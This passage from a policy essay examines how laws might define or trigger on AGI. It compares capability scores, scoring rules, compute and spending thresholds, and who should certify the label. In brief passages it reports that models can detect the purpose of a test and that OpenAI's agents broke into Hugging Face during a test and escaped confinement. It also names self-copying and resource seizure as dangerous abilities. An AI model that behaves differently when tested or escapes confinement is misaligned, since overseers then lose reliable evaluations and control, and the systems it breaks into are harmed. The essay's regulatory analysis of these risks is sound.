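In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a study of how to judge claims about AGI, Aguilera Briones (2026) writes that most people's idea of AGI matches the "competent" level. The DeepMind group rated the leading language models of 2023 "emerging", and Todd reports that they kept that rating in a 2025 update, before Astra existed.

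Levels would suit a law better than a yes-or-no definition, because duties could increase gradually. If reaching the next level meant only one more audit a year, a company would have little reason to dispute which level its system had reached.

The DeepMind framework describes what a good set of tests would need but, as Aguilera Briones points out, doesn't supply one for a regulator to run. 吴 (2026) explains in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, a Chinese essay on how to tell that AGI has really arrived, that DeepMind has also divided thinking into ten dimensions for evaluation. A regulator would still have to choose the tasks and find enough skilled people for the comparison. Suppose a model does better than 50 out of 100 randomly chosen accountants. Its true rank among all accountants could plausibly be anywhere from the 40th to the 60th percentile, so even a comparison with 100 accountants couldn't settle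 whether it had reached the "competent" level in accounting.

### The ten-domain score

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They based their measure on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of test results. The measure covers ten domains, each worth up to 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% means AGI.

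| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

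These results are now mainly of historical interest, because AI has improved a great deal since GPT-5 came out in August 2025. In August 2026, the project's page, also called *A Definition of AGI*, still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and Astra appears to have no published score.

The measure is much more concrete than OpenAI's charter, but it has no official exam or examiner. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks, give sample questions, and expect people to grade a system themselves with the best tests available. That makes it harder for a company to train a model on the exact questions, but it also means two honest graders could disagree about whether the same model meets a legal threshold.

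### How the scoring rule can decide the result

Even if every grader agreed on the ten scores, a law would need a rule for combining them. Suppose a system scores 100 out of 100 in nine domains and 10 in storing long-term memories. Here are three ways to combine the scores:

plain average = (9 × 100 + 10) ÷ 10 = 91

geometric mean = (100^9 × 10)^(1/10) ≈ 79

minimum = 10

The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so one very low score lowers it much more than it lowers the plain average. If a law set the threshold for AGI at 90, this system would qualify as AGI under the plain average but not under the other two rules. At 75, it would also qualify under the geometric mean.

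The plain average lets a strength make up for a weakness. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that this is wrong for general intelligence because abilities depend on one another. A person with excellent reasoning who could not form new memories would struggle in most jobs. GPT-5 had earlier received a total of 58%, but Fourati calculated 16% by the geometric mean and 0% by the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more.

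Even the 16% depends on a technical choice. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaced GPT-5's zero for memory with a tiny positive number. Using 1% instead would have given about 39%. Fourati prefers to average the results of many rules, from lenient to strict, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24%. That measure is sensible for research but would be hard to explain to a jury.

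Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a total score can mislead, since a system could score 90% overall but have no long-term memory, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. The ten scores could tell a regulator more than the total, but a legal threshold still needs a rule for turning them into a yes-or-no decision. The right rule depends on the law's purpose. Using the lowest score might suit a law about replacing workers, because a worker who can't remember the previous day is hard to employ. It would be a poor fit for a law about cyberattacks, because an attack may take only an afternoon and so may not require long-term memory.

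A law would also have to specify which software testers may use. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, for example, was 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software. 吴 treats the lower score as closer to a measure of the model and the higher one as a measure of a complete, carefully tuned system. The complete system matters more for safety because that is what people will use.

Changing the definition can affect the result as much as changing the average. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check whether several kinds of definition supported the claim that AI is already AGI because it beats a well-educated adult at many tasks. A definition based on performance at chosen tasks could support the claim. The ten-domain score and earlier ARC tests did not, and OpenAI's economic definition was inconclusive without evidence about jobs. The definitions clearly gave different results, although Aguilera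 Briones did all the scoring alone and other people might rate them differently.

### Rules that rely on a poor proxy

Lawmakers often regulate something they can identify easily in place of the thing they care about. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, which uses speed as a proxy for danger. Some people drive safely at 60 or dangerously at 50, but police can enforce a number much more easily than an instruction to drive safely.

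A poor proxy can defeat the law. The Institute for Law & AI gives two examples:

- The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before it had completed a full circle, so it did not break the treaty. The two sides agreed a better ban only in 1979.
- The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 required royalties on digital recording equipment. Congress expected people to use digital tape and left recordings on computer hard drives out of the definition. A court later held that an early MP3 player was outside the law because it copied files from a hard drive.

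If a law is meant to prevent catastrophe, AGI is a proxy for the danger too. An AGI trigger would leave out a model that is brilliant at hacking but poor at everything else, and include a general office assistant with good safeguards. Lawmakers normally accept an imperfect proxy because it is easier to measure than the real concern, but AGI is harder to measure than some of the dangers it would stand in for. Experts can test whether a model can break into a well-protected browser, as OpenAI did with Astra, without deciding whether it is as intelligent as a person.

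*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends using few proxies, reviewing them often and writing a rule's purpose into the law. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) also advises using technical proxies sparingly, and favours regulating how people use AI and what effects it has. This approach works well for hiring or lending, where a regulator can see the use, but less well for a model that could do serious damage before its developer has sold it to anyone.

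Direct tests of danger can also be unreliable. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser (2026) warns that measures lose their value once companies compete to do well on them, and that models can detect the purpose of a test. Replacing a compromised test with a harder one may only restart the process. Gasser therefore calls for oversight that can detect when its own tests are failing. A regulator could, for example, compare a model's test results with its behaviour in real use and investigate if they differ.

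### Can courts handle a vague term?

Courts regularly apply vague terms. Negligence law depends on "reasonable care", and judges have made its meaning clearer by using it to decide thousands of disputes. A vague term can also be harder to evade than a numerical threshold. A developer can stop training just below 10^26 operations, but it would have trouble convincing a judge that a system running most of the developer's business wasn't AGI.

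*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, a lawyer's essay from September 2025, gives the main reply. It argues that society can absorb a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but may not survive a mistake about a technology that could cause human extinction. A ban has to work before the harm happens, so it can't wait for case law. The essay proposes precise limits on dangerous abilities, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself or seize resources, similar to the limits on nuclear material in treaties.

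The essay is a little unfair to some broad bans. A law against AI that could cause extinction can be enforced before any disaster happens, since regulators in many industries forbid risks in advance. But someone would still have to show which systems carry the risk, and that requires specific limits like those the essay recommends.

Case law would also be slow to settle the meaning of AGI. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so courts would hear few cases, and each could take years. Musk's federal lawsuit against OpenAI took about 21 months just to reach a verdict on timing.

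A regulator could make a vague rule more workable by answering questions in advance. One reader of the essay, who works in Tokyo, suggested Japan's tax authority as a model. The authority keeps some lines deliberately vague, but it publishes answers to companies' questions and generally follows those answers unless a company exploits a loophole in bad faith. The reader admits that this could encourage corruption and instability, and thinks it works because the officials are professional. An AI regulator would need time to earn trust in its own officials.

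How much vagueness is acceptable depends on what the rule does. If "AGI" only required a developer to notify a regulator, a mistake would mean some extra paperwork, and developers could give notice when in doubt. The term would be a much worse basis for a prison sentence. A ban on catastrophic technology could rely mainly on precise limits, with a power to temporarily stop a project that seems dangerous in a way the limits don't cover.

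### Is AGI a milestone at all?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a more basic objection in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They argue that a declaration of AGI would give businesses and governments nothing to act on, whichever definition the company used.

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapon. Everyone could tell that the bomb had worked, and its effects were immediate. They argue that neither would be true of AGI. A new technology changes the economy only after companies build products, train staff and reorganise their work, which took decades with electricity and computers. How much control an AI system has depends on what people connect it to as well as on its abilities. They conclude that we could meaningfully identify AGI only after seeing its effects.

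The evidence on jobs fits this fairly well so far. Huxiu's essay on GPT-6 cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to be adding staff. But the effects are uneven. The essay also cites a finding that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was 19% lower than expected.

Capability doesn't rise in an obvious step either. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on it in August 2025, GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7 in April 2026 and Claude Fable 5 162.5 in June. The likely ranges for the last two models overlap almost completely. A legal threshold of 162 would have separated them, but nobody could be confident that their true scores were on different sides of it.

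Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing about the economy than about safety, because a cyberattack doesn't need decades of adoption to do harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. They could reply that the developer gave its agents too much access and too little supervision, which is a reason to regulate both. But OpenAI had tried to confine the agents and they got out, so people don't always control how much power a system has.

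They also accept that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, and they want an early warning of it. They point out that definitions of AGI don't provide one, because AI could reach AGI long before recursive self-improvement, or long after. A threshold for automating AI research, like the ones in company safety frameworks, would be more useful.

### A declaration as a signal to act

The best case for an official declaration of AGI is that it could get governments to do things they keep putting off. When the World Health Organization declares an international health emergency, it gives governments a shared signal and a reason to act on the same day. A declaration of AGI could similarly start a timetable. Ministers might have 90 days to report on security and a year to propose changes to unemployment benefits, education and liability law. If the declaration turned out to be mistaken,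 it would waste officials' time but wouldn't force a company to close.

Todd gives a reason to save the word "AGI" for this purpose. If people call today's models AGI and little changes, they may conclude that AGI was never a big deal and ignore later warnings. Todd thinks a system that really could do almost everything people do might dramatically speed up science and economic growth, and wants people to be ready.

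Governments can prepare without a declaration. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) called Astra only "proto-AGI" but argued that schools should change anyway, because a system can make their assumptions out of date before it meets anyone's definition of AGI. This is the right advice for schools, but a fixed deadline may still help a legislature with many other urgent problems.

### Who gains from the label?

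Companies will argue for or against calling a system AGI depending on which benefits them. Under the old Microsoft contract, OpenAI could have gained a lot by declaring AGI. Even without such a clause, Narayanan and Kapoor see "enormous incentives" for AI companies to declare it, since doing so could support their valuations and help them attract customers and staff. If AGI triggered a ban, the same companies would have a strong reason to deny that they had built it.

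A company that wanted AGI status for the system that scored 100 in nine domains and 10 in memory would argue for using the plain average, 91, and for testing with every available tool. If AGI status would lead to a ban, the company would instead argue for using the minimum, 10, and for testing the model alone. It could make either case without falsifying any scores. OpenAI had a similar choice with ARC-AGI-3 and highlighted the 99.9% in its launch post for Astra.

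A company could also design its product to avoid meeting the definition. If a ban used the minimum score, a developer could leave long-term memory out of its model and let customers add it with separate software. The model would legally fall short of AGI, but customers would have much the same system. This is a serious weakness in a trigger, because the company would avoid the ban without making anything safer.

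Companies that don't build AI models also have interests in whether a system is called AGI. Nvidia, whose chief executive announced that AGI had arrived, sells the chips used to train them. Forrester, a consultancy that advises businesses on technology, wrote its own criteria for AGI in August 2025, and its *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* later declared that they had been met. Publishing the criteria first was good practice, since it made them harder to adjust to the result, but a consultancy can't turn its own definition into a public standard. A developer's rivals might want its model declared AGI if that would take the model off the market.

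### Who should decide?

No one who stands to gain from the outcome should decide whether a system counts as AGI. Aguilera Briones suggests checking who wrote a definition, who benefits from the result, who certifies it, whether anyone can verify or appeal the decision, and who can change the rules. OpenAI's charter does poorly on these checks because the company wrote the definition and can revise it. The ARC benchmarks do better because a non-profit publishes each version, but it also designs the tests and decides when to replace them.

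A developer's own test results shouldn't settle whether a system counts as AGI either. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that five figures in OpenAI's launch post changed after publication. The post first gave Astra's hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, as 4.2%, then as 2%, then as 4.2% again. These may have been innocent corrections, but a legal duty can't depend on figures that a company can change after publishing them.

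The best arrangement would probably divide the work among several bodies. The legislature would state the purpose of the rule and the consequences of triggering it. A technical agency would maintain the tests and announce changes before they took effect. Independent evaluators would run the tests with full access to the system. A regulator would then decide whether the system qualified as AGI and publish its reasons as far as security allowed, and its decision could be appealed quickly in court. The developer would have to provide evidence, but its own claim about whether the system was AGI would not be conclusive.

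Most countries would have to rely on definitions written elsewhere. Aguilera Briones argues that they need enough expertise to challenge a foreign definition and refuse changes that don't suit them, but don't need to invent a definition themselves. Smaller countries could share one testing agency, which would be much cheaper than building their own leading AI models.

### Comparing the alternatives in Case C

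Case C, the small model that its developer and outside testers call AGI, has a weakness to expose in every kind of trigger.

| Trigger | Main advantage | Main problem | Does it cover Case C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer declares AGI | Easy to see | The developer controls it | Yes, until the developer learns to keep quiet |
| A regulator finds that the model is AGI | Covers small models | Slow, and open to dispute | Probably, after training |
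| Training compute | Known in advance | Misses efficient models | Not at 10^25 or 10^26 operations |
| A dangerous capability | Close to the actual risk | Needs good tests | Only if the model has a listed ability |
| The company's size or spending | Covers everything the company builds | Misses small companies | No |

A trigger that depended on a declaration would also treat Cases A and B differently, although they involve the same model. One that depended on a regulator's finding would at least avoid this inconsistency.

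Compute is still the best early signal for very large models, but it becomes less reliable as training methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient every year, then in a little over four years a developer could match Case A's model using Case C's compute. Compute also doesn't show how people use a model. Tech Policy Press argues that a small system in a sensitive setting can do more harm than a large one in a research laboratory, and that compute thresholds may push companies towards more efficient but less transparent models or towards countries with weaker rules.

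Capability thresholds track risk more closely. The Case C model would meet one if it could find and exploit unknown software flaws, whatever its size. If it had none of the listed dangerous capabilities, it might need no more supervision than other software, even if it were AGI. However, the list may be incomplete, or a small developer's model may not be tested in time. Models therefore need regular testing during training as well as before release.

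Rules aimed at companies would avoid the need to decide which model was AGI. A law could apply to any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research, and require it to protect its models, report incidents and monitor internal use. Such a law would also cover companies whose abilities are spread over several systems. A rule for Astra alone, for example, would have missed a more capable internal model at OpenAI. The AGI Society points out that this model produced OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, while Astra formalised and checked it.

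Spending would not catch the developer in Case C, however. On Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed, and at a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip, the final training run would cost about

4.5 × 10^24 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15 × 3,600) × $2 ≈ $6 million

Salaries and failed experiments would add to this, but the total could easily stay far below any threshold meant for the largest companies. If one of those companies then bought the developer, the duties would begin immediately, even though the model had not changed.

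Whether combining triggers helps depends on how they are combined. A rule is narrower if it requires both a model above a compute threshold and a developer above a revenue threshold, as the state laws do for their heaviest duties, and broader if any one trigger is enough. Another reader of the lawyer's essay described a ban of the broader kind, covering any model with more than 10^12 parameters, more than 10^25 training operations, or an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The Case C model is below the first two limits but would almost certainly exceed the third. GPT-4 exceeded the third in 2023, which shows how quickly a fixed test score can become too strict.

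A better combination would use broad triggers for light duties and narrow ones for heavy duties. High compute, very wide use, or independent test results close to those of the best models could each require a developer to notify a regulator and allow testing. Only a dangerous capability found in that testing would bring strict security rules or delay a release. In Case C, the outside testers' results would alert the regulator to the model, and its developer would face heavy duties only if the model turned out to be dangerous.

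This would still miss a small developer that trained the same model, published no results and used it only in-house. The regulator would have to learn about it from an employee, a cloud computing supplier or an accident.
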